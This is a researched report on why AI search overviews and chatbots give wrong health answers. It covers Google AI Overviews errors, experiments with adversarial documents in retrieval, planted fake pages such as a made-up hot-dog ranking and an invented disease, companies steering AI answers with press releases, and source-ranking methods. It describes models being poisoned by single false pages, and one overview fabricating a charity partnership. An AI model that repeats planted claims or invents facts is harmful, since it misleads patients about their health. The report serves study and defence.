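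- **A copied error:** many pages repeat one mistake, which then looks like agreement.
- **A lone false page:** nobody reliable has written about the subject, so nothing in the search results contradicts the page.

False sources and misread sources need different remedies. Blocking unreliable websites would keep out many false pages, but it wouldn't stop a model from misreading a hospital's page.

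### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026, the British newspaper the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving people misleading health advice. Charities had been collecting examples for months. In March 2025, the charity Marie Curie and the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for people who work in health information, brought 70 health organizations together online to discuss the overviews. That July, the charities presented their examples to Google in PIF's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. PIF then worked with the Guardian on its articles, according to PIF's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*.

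Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes how Guardian reporters ran health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the results. In one overview, Google told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Many of these patients need such foods to keep their weight up, and those who lose too much weight may not be well enough for treatment. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect". The charity didn't trace the advice to a particular page. It may have come from an inaccurate page, or from an accurate one for people with a different digestive problem.

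The search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned a list of numbers. The British Liver Trust found that the first summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of the references were American and one was Indian, and the Trust warned that the figures could differ from normal British ones by up to a factor of ten. Those pages may have been correct for readers in their own countries. The overview also didn't mention that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so even with the correct range, a patient could wrongly conclude that nothing was the matter.

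Another overview listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, called "completely wrong information". A pap test looks for abnormal cells in the cervix. The model may have misread an accurate page about vaginal cancer that mentioned the test, but this is a guess. The Guardian found that repeating a search could bring up a different summary with different sources, which makes such errors hard to trace.

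The charities' own report contains more cases, and some are easier to sort by route.

| Subject | What the overview got wrong | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | Told patients to avoid foods that many of them need | Unclear: a false page, or advice meant for other people |
| Liver blood tests | Gave ranges without allowing for sex, age, ethnicity or country | Accurate pages without their context |
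| Pap test | Listed it as a test for vaginal cancer | Unclear, perhaps a misread page |
| Mania | Said that an episode lasts a week, when a week is the minimum | Misread page |
| Multiple sclerosis | Treated two separate diagnoses, primary and secondary progressive, as stages of one illness | Misread page, or the model's own inference from the names |
| Eating disorders | Recommended a single 500-calorie meal on some days | False or unsuitable pages |
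| Baby sleep | Said that a safe-sleep charity had worked with the maker of a baby bed | None: the charity found no page that said so |

The mental health charity Mind blamed the eating disorder advice on the amount of poor nutrition content online. The last case fits none of the four routes. The charity involved, the Lullaby Trust, had never worked with the company and concluded that the model had made the story up.

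Misreading also happens outside health. Xu and colleagues found overviews on other subjects with claims that contradicted a cited page. Their check would miss the liver ranges, because no page contradicted them.

### Google's reply and what has happened since

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that as far as it could tell, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It said the vast majority of overviews were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets. Google's clinicians then reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was "not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

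Google and the charity could both be right about the liver tests, since accurate numbers from a good website can still mislead people they don't apply to. Google's defense is weaker for the pancreatic cancer diet, because a link to a reputable site doesn't show that the site recommended avoiding fat or was addressing people with this cancer. Google's statement also covered only "many" of the cases, and Google didn't say which.

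By January 11, Google had removed the overviews for two searches, the one about liver blood tests and "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that "lft reference range" still produced one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that when the news site TechCrunch tested that search several hours later, the overview had gone too. At the end of the month, the British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the changes but warned that people who worded the question differently might still get a misleading overview.

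In March 2026, Google confirmed that it had also removed "What People Suggest", a feature that used AI to collect health tips from sites such as Reddit, Quora and X, as TechSpot reports. Google said it removed the feature to simplify the results page, not because of quality or safety, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). The removal is therefore weak evidence that Google has changed its position on advice from forums.

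On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich took a stricter view and held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI overview about a publishing house, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The decision is an interim injunction and does not concern health, but the same reasoning could apply to medical claims.

Google responded that its overviews "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That argument makes some sense when an overview repeats a false page. It doesn't work when an overview misstates an accurate page, because the overview introduced the error.

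In Britain, the Patient Information Forum has organized an open letter asking the government to lead work on a national framework for AI health information. In Agnoli and colleagues' September 2026 audit, more than a fifth of the overviews checked for specific inaccurate or harmful claims contained at least one.

### Copied errors and lone false pages

None of the charities' cases clearly involves a copied error. The closest case comes from Bupa, a healthcare company. A dental website had copied Bupa's article about vaping, and an overview cited the copy instead of the original. The article was accurate, so the copying did no medical harm, but a mistake in it would have spread the same way. Sarcoma UK also found an overview that repeated the outdated idea that injuries can promote sarcoma, a type of cancer. Copying may have kept that idea in circulation, although nobody has traced the pages.

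The best-documented case of a single false page getting into AI answers comes from outside health. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported on an article he had put on his own website ranking technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. He wrote it in 20 minutes and made all of it up, including the championship on which he based the ranking. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated his claims, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026).

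No reliable source had written about hot-dog-eating reporters, so nothing in the search results contradicted the article. Similarly, when a company invents a name for its own therapy, reliable sources probably haven't written about the therapy under that name, so a search for it may return only the company's claims. Google may screen health searches more strictly than searches about hot dogs, but Germain's test can't show whether it does.

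### What one false page does to a model

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens after a model receives a false page. It used 49 health questions from public test collections in which people had already judged the pages. Of these, 22 were about COVID-19 treatments and 27 were about other remedies, such as duct tape for warts.

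The researchers gave models helpful documents, which support the correct answer, and harmful ones, which support a wrong and possibly dangerous answer. They also used deliberately misleading documents, which two of them had created with language models in earlier work. The table shows the percentage of neutrally worded questions that models answered correctly when given one document or none.

| What the model read | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
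|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page that a model had rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| New page arguing for the wrong answer | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

An ordinary harmful page cut GPT-4.1's success rate on general health questions by more than half. When a language model wrote a page from scratch to support the wrong answer, GPT-4.1 answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The researchers suggest that these new pages were more persuasive because the models didn't have to work around existing text. Harmful pages that a model had only rewritten did less damage than the originals, so AI writing doesn't automatically make a false claim more convincing.

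The four other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, followed the same broad pattern. All six did better on COVID-19, perhaps because their developers had trained them to resist well-known myths about the pandemic. Developers give less attention to claims about obscure remedies, and the same would be true of claims about stem cells for autism.

These models are old now, and the test was harsh, because it may be reasonable for a model given a single page to answer from that page. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer took the right side, and its ratings closely matched those of a second judge. Neither judge checked whether the answers were complete or their other details true.

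### Why a helpful page protects

Adding a helpful page to a false one greatly improved accuracy. When the question's wording favored the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time after reading only a new page arguing for the wrong answer. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came first and 45.0% if it came second.

The helpful page is evidence against the false one. It also states the correct claim, which may match what the model learned in training. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

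GPT-4.1 answered the same questions correctly 92.5% of the time without any documents, so the parent would have been better off if the assistant hadn't searched. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence in any position minimizes the damage, but that is too optimistic for the most persuasive pages. Some of the remaining failures may be less serious than they look, however, because an answer that called the evidence mixed would also have counted as a failure.

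The balance of the evidence had an even larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 ten passages, eight from one side and two from the other, with the majority first. When the eight were helpful, its answers were almost always correct. When the eight came from new pages arguing for the wrong answer, it was right on only 4.35% of the general health questions, even with wording that favored the truth. An error copied across many pages may therefore outweigh a few good pages. The result rests on fewer than 30 questions, and the order of the passages may have contributed to it.

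In a further test, a reranking program chose the ten passages from all the documents, more than three-quarters of which were misleading. More than nine in ten of its choices came from the deliberately misleading documents, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of neutrally worded general health questions correctly. This shows what can happen when most pages on a subject are false, and ordinary searches should turn out better.

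### Leading questions

Amirshahi and colleagues also changed the wording of each question. For a treatment that doesn't work, the wording that favored the correct answer expressed doubt about the claim and asked the model to agree. The wording that favored the wrong answer said that a doctor had recommended the treatment and asked how it works. For treatments that do work, the researchers swapped the two wordings. GPT-4.1's percentages on general health questions were as follows.

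| What the model read | Wording favors the truth | Neutral | Wording favors the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| Helpful page | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| Harmful page | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| New page arguing for the wrong answer | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

A parent who asks "How do stem cells treat autism?" assumes that they do. To answer correctly, the model has to reject that assumption, and if the parent says a doctor recommended the treatment, it has to contradict the doctor too. Describing how the treatment is supposed to work is an easier way to be helpful. The assumption affects the answer less when the model has a reliable page to draw on, and hardly at all when a false page has already led it to the wrong answer.

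The researchers write that the same order held across models and sets of questions, but their results include exceptions. When GPT-5 was given a helpful page on COVID-19, it answered correctly 95.8% of the time if the question's wording favored the error and 86.0% if it favored the truth. Leading questions often make wrong answers more likely, but not for every model and page.

In a real search, the wording of a question also affects which pages are found. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so their results leave out that part of the effect. A parent can avoid much of the problem by asking "Do stem cells help children with autism?", which allows the answer to be no.

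### Pages made to be found

For decades, sellers have shaped web pages to rank well in search engines, and many now try to get AI assistants to repeat their claims. Some publish pages that closely match the questions customers are likely to ask. Others publish lists of the "best" products with their own brand at the top, or issue press releases that an assistant may treat as independent reporting. Nearly a quarter of the links in Snyder and colleagues' stem cell tests led to treatment sellers, although most of those companies may have been advertising in the usual way.

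Germain found more direct evidence, Gizmodo reports. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI to repeat the false claim that its products are "free from side effects", and an answer about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came straight from promotional press releases. The press releases may contain nothing false, but a company's opinion of itself is poor evidence of which clinic is best.

In The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), a Google spokesperson described the fight against manipulation as a game of cat and mouse. Google says it has robust protections and has acted against pages stuffed with search terms and against low-quality lists that promote particular brands.

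Honest publishers can influence AI answers too. After the MS Society saw the overview that confused two forms of multiple sclerosis, it published a page answering the question, and the overview then gave the right answer. The charity had found the error by chance and doesn't consider this a sustainable way to correct AI. A single page with false information can presumably change an answer just as easily.

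Language models have also made pages much cheaper to produce. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *Synthetic Sources?*, an audit published in May 2026. They collected 26,266 different sources and could read the text of 19,154. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

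The true share is probably higher than 16%. Pangram flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited and wrongly flagged none written by people, the true share would be 16% / (1 − 0.314), or about 23%. This estimate is rough because nobody confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written.

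The 16% covers all three subjects, and the environment had the highest share, so the figure for health alone may be lower. AI-written pages also aren't necessarily false, since a hospital might use a model to draft a leaflet that a doctor then checks. But 97.1% of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, and most of the websites in the audit received only one or two citations. Such little-known sites are hard for readers to evaluate, and one person can use a language model to fill many of them with reworded versions of the same claim.

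### Wrong answers and harmed patients

There is strong evidence that AI answers contain false and misleading health claims, but much weaker evidence that those claims have injured people. The experts who spoke to the Guardian described what could happen if a patient followed the advice. For the pancreatic cancer overview to cause harm, a patient would have to see it, follow it despite any advice from a dietitian, and lose enough weight to affect treatment. Each step is plausible, but no study has counted how many people go through all of them.

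Between August and October 2025, 62 organizations replied to a Patient Information Forum survey of its members. Almost half had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI overviews, and nearly one in ten, or about six, had evidence that misinformation in the overviews had affected someone who uses their services (*Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews*, 2025). "Affected" could mean anything from a worried phone call to a missed appointment. Organizations with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply.

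In a 2026 survey by the health technology company Philips, seven in ten clinicians said they had had to correct misinformation from AI. This shows that patients believe some of what they read, or at least take it seriously enough to ask about it, and that doctors catch some errors in time. But people who are falsely reassured by a liver test range may never make an appointment, so a survey of doctors would miss them.

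Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that the lack of evidence is part of the problem. When AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Without those records, we can't conclude that harm is either common or rare. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, and a similar system for AI advice would at least give researchers cases to investigate.

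## What happens when an official or scholarly source is wrong?

People who worry about AI health answers are often told to stick to official and academic sources. Consumer Reports suggests telling a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. That rule would keep the stem cell clinic out of the parent's answer, but it wouldn't protect the parent from errors in a government page or journal article.

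### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents on its website that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". It changed the page on November 19, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. In the new version, the CDC wrote that the statement that vaccines don't cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had not excluded a link with the vaccines given to infants. Patient Care Online (2025) reports that the CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

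CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the health department made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Andrew Dixon, a department spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the new page cited no new research. The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but still called the claim not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*).

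Medical and autism organizations rejected the new text at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), said it promoted false information. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), from national autism and disability groups, pointed to dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people, none of which had confirmed a causal link. The health department has itself been looking for evidence of such a link but had found none by August 2026, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

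The CDC's argument is partly true, because studies can't rule out every small effect. If researchers follow a million children and find autism equally common with and without a vaccine, give or take 3%, a 1% rise is still possible, and a larger study would still leave room for a smaller one. But if a claim were evidence-based only when studies had ruled out every such effect, nobody could call "Carrots do not cause autism" evidence-based either. Reviewers who use GRADE assess how certain the evidence is, and they don't require it to exclude every conceivable effect.

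Most of the usual quality checks would miss the problem, because the page has a ".gov" address, a well-known institution behind it and a recent date. Google's guidance for its raters is better suited to catching it, because its test of expert consensus applies to official-looking publishers too. An AI answer that repeated the page accurately would be well grounded in a highly rated source but would still mislead the parent.

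The page's layout could also mislead software that cuts pages into passages. According to KFF Health News, the CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", and added an asterisk because of an agreement with a senator. Two systems could cite the same page and give opposite answers if one retrieved only the heading and the other retrieved only the text below it.

In another recent case, the White House warned on September 22, 2025, against taking paracetamol (acetaminophen) during pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of 78 publications, concludes that the warnings contradicted the scientific evidence. The government had presented statistical associations as established fact and hadn't mentioned the risks of untreated fever and pain.

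### What AI assistants do with the CDC's advice

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by staff at a University of Pennsylvania research center. Almost a year after the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, ChatGPT still gave the older answer, that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. It also passed on the CDC's recommendation of two doses. A careful pediatrician might do the same, using the CDC for the schedule and other sources on autism. But the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT had retrieved the changed page and discounted it or had never seen it.

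*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports a more systematic test of eleven common vaccine myths. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all of them, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. As with the well-known COVID-19 myths, training probably helps models resist a single bad page. They would have much less background knowledge to draw on if an agency changed its advice about a rare drug interaction. Future models will also train on the CDC's new text and on the many sites that quote it.

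The US government now runs a chatbot that applies a strict version of the rule. America.gov launched on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". It was developed using Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). The physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. She found that it got some things right and others wrong, and published her results the day after the launch in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

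This design should produce mixed results. If America.gov works as promised, it can't use the AAP's page to correct the CDC's. It can still answer correctly when another government page is accurate, or when the underlying model learned the correct information in training. It can also misinterpret an accurate page. Before blaming the rule for a wrong answer, a tester would have to check whether the error appears on the cited page.

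The date of such a test matters too. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on September 30 some users got answers and others got refusals. Those questions weren't about health, but the same government controls both the chatbot and the pages it cites, so the chatbot's health answers could change just as quickly.

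### An invented disease

Academic sources can fail differently, because almost anyone can write something that looks like a paper. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly discolors the eyelids of people who spend too long at a screen. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before other scientists have reviewed them.

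The team planted obvious clues that the paper was fake, which Osmanovic Thunström lists in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The team also wrote in the methods section that the whole paper is made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgments.

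ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated the false information, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). But when Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbots she tested first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

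*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three human researchers then made the same mistake, citing the preprints in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the models treat the condition as more real. That is plausible, since the disease now had a peer-reviewed source, but she didn't compare the models' answers with and without the Cureus paper.

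Her experiment shows that AI assistants can present a fake disease as real, but not how often they do. It also can't show how much the academic format helped, because the blog posts were describing the disease at the same time. And no reliable sources covered bixonimania or the invented hot-dog championship, whereas thousands of real papers would contradict a fake one claiming that insulin doesn't lower blood sugar.

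### False advice in a doctor's letter

The Mount Sinai test of 20 models, which found them more trusting of doctors' language than of social media posts, also measured how large the difference was. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published it in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. They used three kinds of text:

- **Hospital discharge notes:** real notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation.
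- **Social media posts:** 140 examples of health misinformation from public forums.
- **Invented cases:** 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of one altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk to soothe it. The researchers asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information, which warned them that something might be wrong. They wouldn't have that warning in ordinary use.

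Dennstädt reports that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted the false advice in hospital notes 46.1% of the time and the claims from Reddit 8.9% of the time. GPT-4o was the most reliable of the models that gave usable answers, accepting 10.6% of false statements overall. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model, accepted more than 60%. Medical training didn't help, and several medically trained models did worse than general ones.

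The fivefold gap between doctors and Reddit must partly reflect how hard the false claims were to spot, and not only how much models trust each source, because the claims differed between the two settings. The Reddit posts included popular myths, such as the use of garlic as a rectal remedy, and the models' training data probably includes people debunking them. The advice about cold milk was new and sounds harmless.

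In a cleaner comparison from the same study, the claim stayed the same and only the words around it changed. The models were more likely to accept a claim when the added text said that a senior clinician with long experience had confirmed it. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the text said instead that many people supported the claim. However, the clinician's endorsement made little difference for the social media claims, perhaps because the models already recognized most of those as false.

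Developers have since updated many of the tested models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and larger models generally did better than small ones, so the percentages are probably too high for the best current assistants. The weakness could still matter for a small company that runs its health chatbot on a cheap model.

### Retracted papers, old guidelines and other countries' rules

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind the findings, but the text usually stays online. The best-known example is a 1998 Lancet paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which started the vaccine scare by suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. The Lancet didn't fully retract it until 2010. A search system that matches words could still rank the paper highly for a question about MMR and autism.

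Ross's team asked ChatGPT for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, and then listed no papers. The distinction was the right one to make, but without a list, nobody could check whether ChatGPT would have labeled the Wakefield paper correctly.

Guidelines go out of date with less notice. In January 2026, the CDC changed its childhood vaccine schedule. It now recommends the vaccine for RSV, a respiratory virus, only for high-risk children, and leaves flu and COVID-19 vaccines to a joint decision between doctor and family, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*. An assistant that relied on a page from 2025 would misstate the current federal schedule.

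But the newest version of a source is sometimes less accurate than an older one. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC, and some have begun to write their own guidance. The old version of the CDC's autism page was the accurate one, and a copy from August 2025 survives on the website of AUCD, an association of disability centers. A system that preferred recent pages from government addresses would choose the CDC's current text over that copy and get the worse answer.

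Guidelines from two countries can also conflict without either being wrong. The CDC recommends a first measles dose at 12 to 15 months and a second at 4 to 6 years. Suppose another country gives the second dose at 18 months because it has had more outbreaks among toddlers. Both schedules may be sensible, but a parent needs the local one, which AI Overviews often fail to cite. Whether vaccines cause autism, however, doesn't depend on the country. An assistant therefore has to work out whether two health bodies disagree about a fact or have made different policy choices.

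### Checks that could catch these errors

No single check covers all these cases.

| Problem | Compare independent bodies | Track dates and versions | Look for retractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's autism page | Shows that the CDC stands apart | Shows a sudden reversal | No help |
| Bixonimania | Finds no body that recognizes it | No help | Helps only after someone exposes the hoax |
| False line in a hospital note | Helps if a guideline covers the advice | No help | No help |
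| Retracted paper | Often helps | Little help | Helps once the journal has acted |
| Superseded schedule | May show a conflict | Identifies the newer version | No help |
| Another country's schedule | May raise a false alarm | No help | No help |

For a parent who asks about vaccines and autism, comparing the conclusions of independent bodies would be the most helpful step. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation told CNN, in an article carried by KRDO, that European countries, Britain, Canada and Mexico all stood by the statement that vaccines don't cause autism. The World Health Organization reached the same conclusion after reviewing research published through 2025.

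The bodies have to be independent for this to work. Suppose five agencies each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a question. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

If five sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 1%. If all five take their wording from the same minister, the chance is still 10%, however many pages agree. The CDC, its parent department and the White House should therefore count as one source on vaccines. Health bodies in different countries are partly independent, because they read many of the same studies but one government can't edit another's website.

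Sources that agree can also be wrong for a while. Early in 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later changed its position. A system that always sided with the majority would have been slow to report the better evidence. Checking why an agency disagrees with the others could reduce this risk. A new systematic review is a good reason to take a lone agency seriously, but a rewritten page with no new research behind it is not.

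Version records would help here. A developer could store each guideline with its publication date, the date of its last evidence review and any change in its conclusion. The record for the CDC page would show that the agency reversed the page's conclusion in November 2025 without a new study to support the change. The system could then look for other sources before using the page. A rule that deleted older versions would remove the evidence of the reversal.

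Retraction checks are easier to automate, since journals publish notices that software can match to a paper. But they can't flag a paper until the journal retracts it, which took 12 years for the Wakefield paper. Government web pages have no comparable system, and agencies can replace a page without publishing a notice. Checking retrieved documents also doesn't remove what a model learned from a paper in training, so a developer would need to check the finished answer as well.

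An assistant can also tell the reader that sources disagree. The statement "The CDC and the AAP have different views on whether vaccines cause autism" is accurate, but it makes a settled question sound open. A better answer would mention the conflict and give a reason for preferring one side: "No. Large studies in several countries have found no link. Since November 2025, the CDC's website has said this conclusion is not evidence-based, but it cited no new research, and pediatricians and other countries' health agencies reject the change."

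How an assistant describes an error in an official source could affect whether parents vaccinate their children. Parents who believe false claims about vaccines are twice as likely to delay or skip vaccination as parents who reject those claims, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty*. The survey can't show that the beliefs cause the delays. KFF also found that when official guidance changes, people online often present the change as proof that the earlier advice was a lie. An assistant that mentions a change without explaining it may add to that suspicion.

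### Should official sources still come first?

There is a good case for keeping official sources as the default. The CDC publishes thousands of pages, and only a few are in dispute. One autism researcher told The Transmitter that most of the agency's other pages on autism remained accurate. The alternatives are also often worse. If an assistant excluded government pages, the parent asking about stem cells for autism would be left with the clinic and the forum.

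Official errors also tend to attract attention. Journalists reported the CDC's change, and doctors responded to it, within a day or so. A false promise on a clinic's website can stay up uncorrected for years.

Against this, an official error reaches more people, and both readers and models are inclined to believe it. A default to official sources therefore needs a low error rate to be worthwhile, and the harm done by each error matters as well. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong under a given rule and *h* the average harm per wrong answer. Putting official sources first does less harm overall if:

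e(official) × h(official) < e(mixed) × h(mixed)

Suppose answers from official sources alone are wrong 2% of the time, and answers from a mixture of sources are wrong 8% of the time. Using only official sources is then better unless the average error from them does more than four times as much harm as the average error from the mixture. These numbers are invented, but real figures would settle much of the argument.

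Researchers could put the same large set of questions to one model under several rules: official sources only, official sources checked against independent bodies, and no preference among sources. Physicians would judge the answers without knowing which rule produced them and rate how much harm each error could do. The questions would have to cover ordinary subjects and politically disputed ones, because a rule that works for sprained ankles could fail for vaccines. The researchers should also give the model the CDC's autism page as it stood before and after November 2025, to see how much the change affects the answer.

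Until someone runs such a test, the most defensible rule is to start with official sources but stop deferring to one when independent medical bodies contradict it on a factual question. An assistant following that rule would still use the CDC's page for the ages at which the CDC recommends measles doses, but would turn to the AAP and foreign health agencies on autism.

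## How can a search system rank health sources by quality?

A developer can build a preference for better sources into the search system, so that it takes effect before the model reads anything. The system can search only approved sources, remove pages that fail a test, or reorder the pages it finds.

### Lists, filters and reranking

An approved list limits the search to websites chosen in advance. America.gov, whose stated policy is to answer only from US government sources, takes this approach. The list keeps the stem cell clinic out of answers unless someone adds it, but it also excludes an excellent page from a small hospital if nobody on the staff has heard of it.

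With a filter, the software searches everything and then removes pages that fail a test, such as a minimum quality score or a ban on companies that sell the treatment in question. A good page from an unfamiliar site can stay in the results, as long as the test doesn't wrongly reject it.

Reranking keeps the pages and changes their order, usually by combining a relevance score with a quality score. A good page that wrongly gets a low score moves down but isn't removed, so scoring errors do less harm. However, bad pages also stay in the results.

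### Scoring the stem cell pages

The simplest way to combine the two scores is a weighted average:

score = w × relevance + (1 − w) × quality

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much relevance counts. Suppose the software gives the parent's three pages the relevance and quality scores below, which are invented.

| Page | Relevance | Quality | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.4 |
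|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic (treatment seller) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.695 | 0.44 |
| Forum thread | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.785 | 0.655 | 0.46 |
| Regulator | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The regulator ranks above the clinic when 0.70*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*) is greater than 0.95*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*). This simplifies to 0.80 > 1.05*w*, so *w* must be below about 0.76. Relevance can therefore count three times as much as quality (*w* = 0.75) and the regulator will still come first.

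But the clinic's page can still reach the model. If the system has room for ten pages and has found only these three, the model receives all of them at any value of *w*. If it has room for only two, it leaves out the clinic's page once *w* falls below 0.5, because the forum thread then ranks higher. A filter is more dependable. A minimum quality score of 0.15 removes the clinic's page and keeps the forum thread, while a minimum of 0.50 removes both.

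Reranking every page on the web would be slow, so systems usually rerank only the most relevant candidates. This can exclude a good source before the system scores its quality. If the software kept only two candidates here, it would drop the regulator's page, whatever the value of *w*.

The result also depends on where the quality scores come from. The clinic's improved page met all four JAMA criteria and the regulator's alert met two, which would make their quality scores 1.0 and 0.5. The clinic's page would then rank above the alert at every value of *w*, and giving quality more weight would widen its lead.

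Some systems avoid choosing a weight by using reciprocal rank fusion, which uses each page's rank in each list, not its score. A page typically gets 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the software adds these up. The clinic ranks first for relevance and third for quality, so it gets 1/61 + 1/63. The regulator ranks third for relevance and first for quality, so it gets the same total, even though it leads by a wide margin on quality and trails by a small one on relevance.

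### The TREC health tracks

Much of the evidence on ranking health pages comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research teams test their search methods on the same questions and documents. From 2019 to 2022, TREC included a competition on health searches, later called the Health Misinformation Track.

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes the track's third year. The organizers wrote questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and took the correct answer to each from a credible source. Teams then searched more than a billion English web pages collected in April 2019. Documents counted as helpful if they encouraged treatments that work or discouraged ones that don't, and as harmful if they did the opposite.

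Assessors judged each page's usefulness, its credibility, and whether it supported the treatment. The organizers converted these judgments into a score from −3 to 12. Very useful, correct pages with excellent credibility scored 12, and useless pages scored 0, higher than any incorrect page. Incorrect pages with excellent credibility scored lowest, so the CDC's page on vaccines and autism would probably rank below an obscure blog making the same claim.

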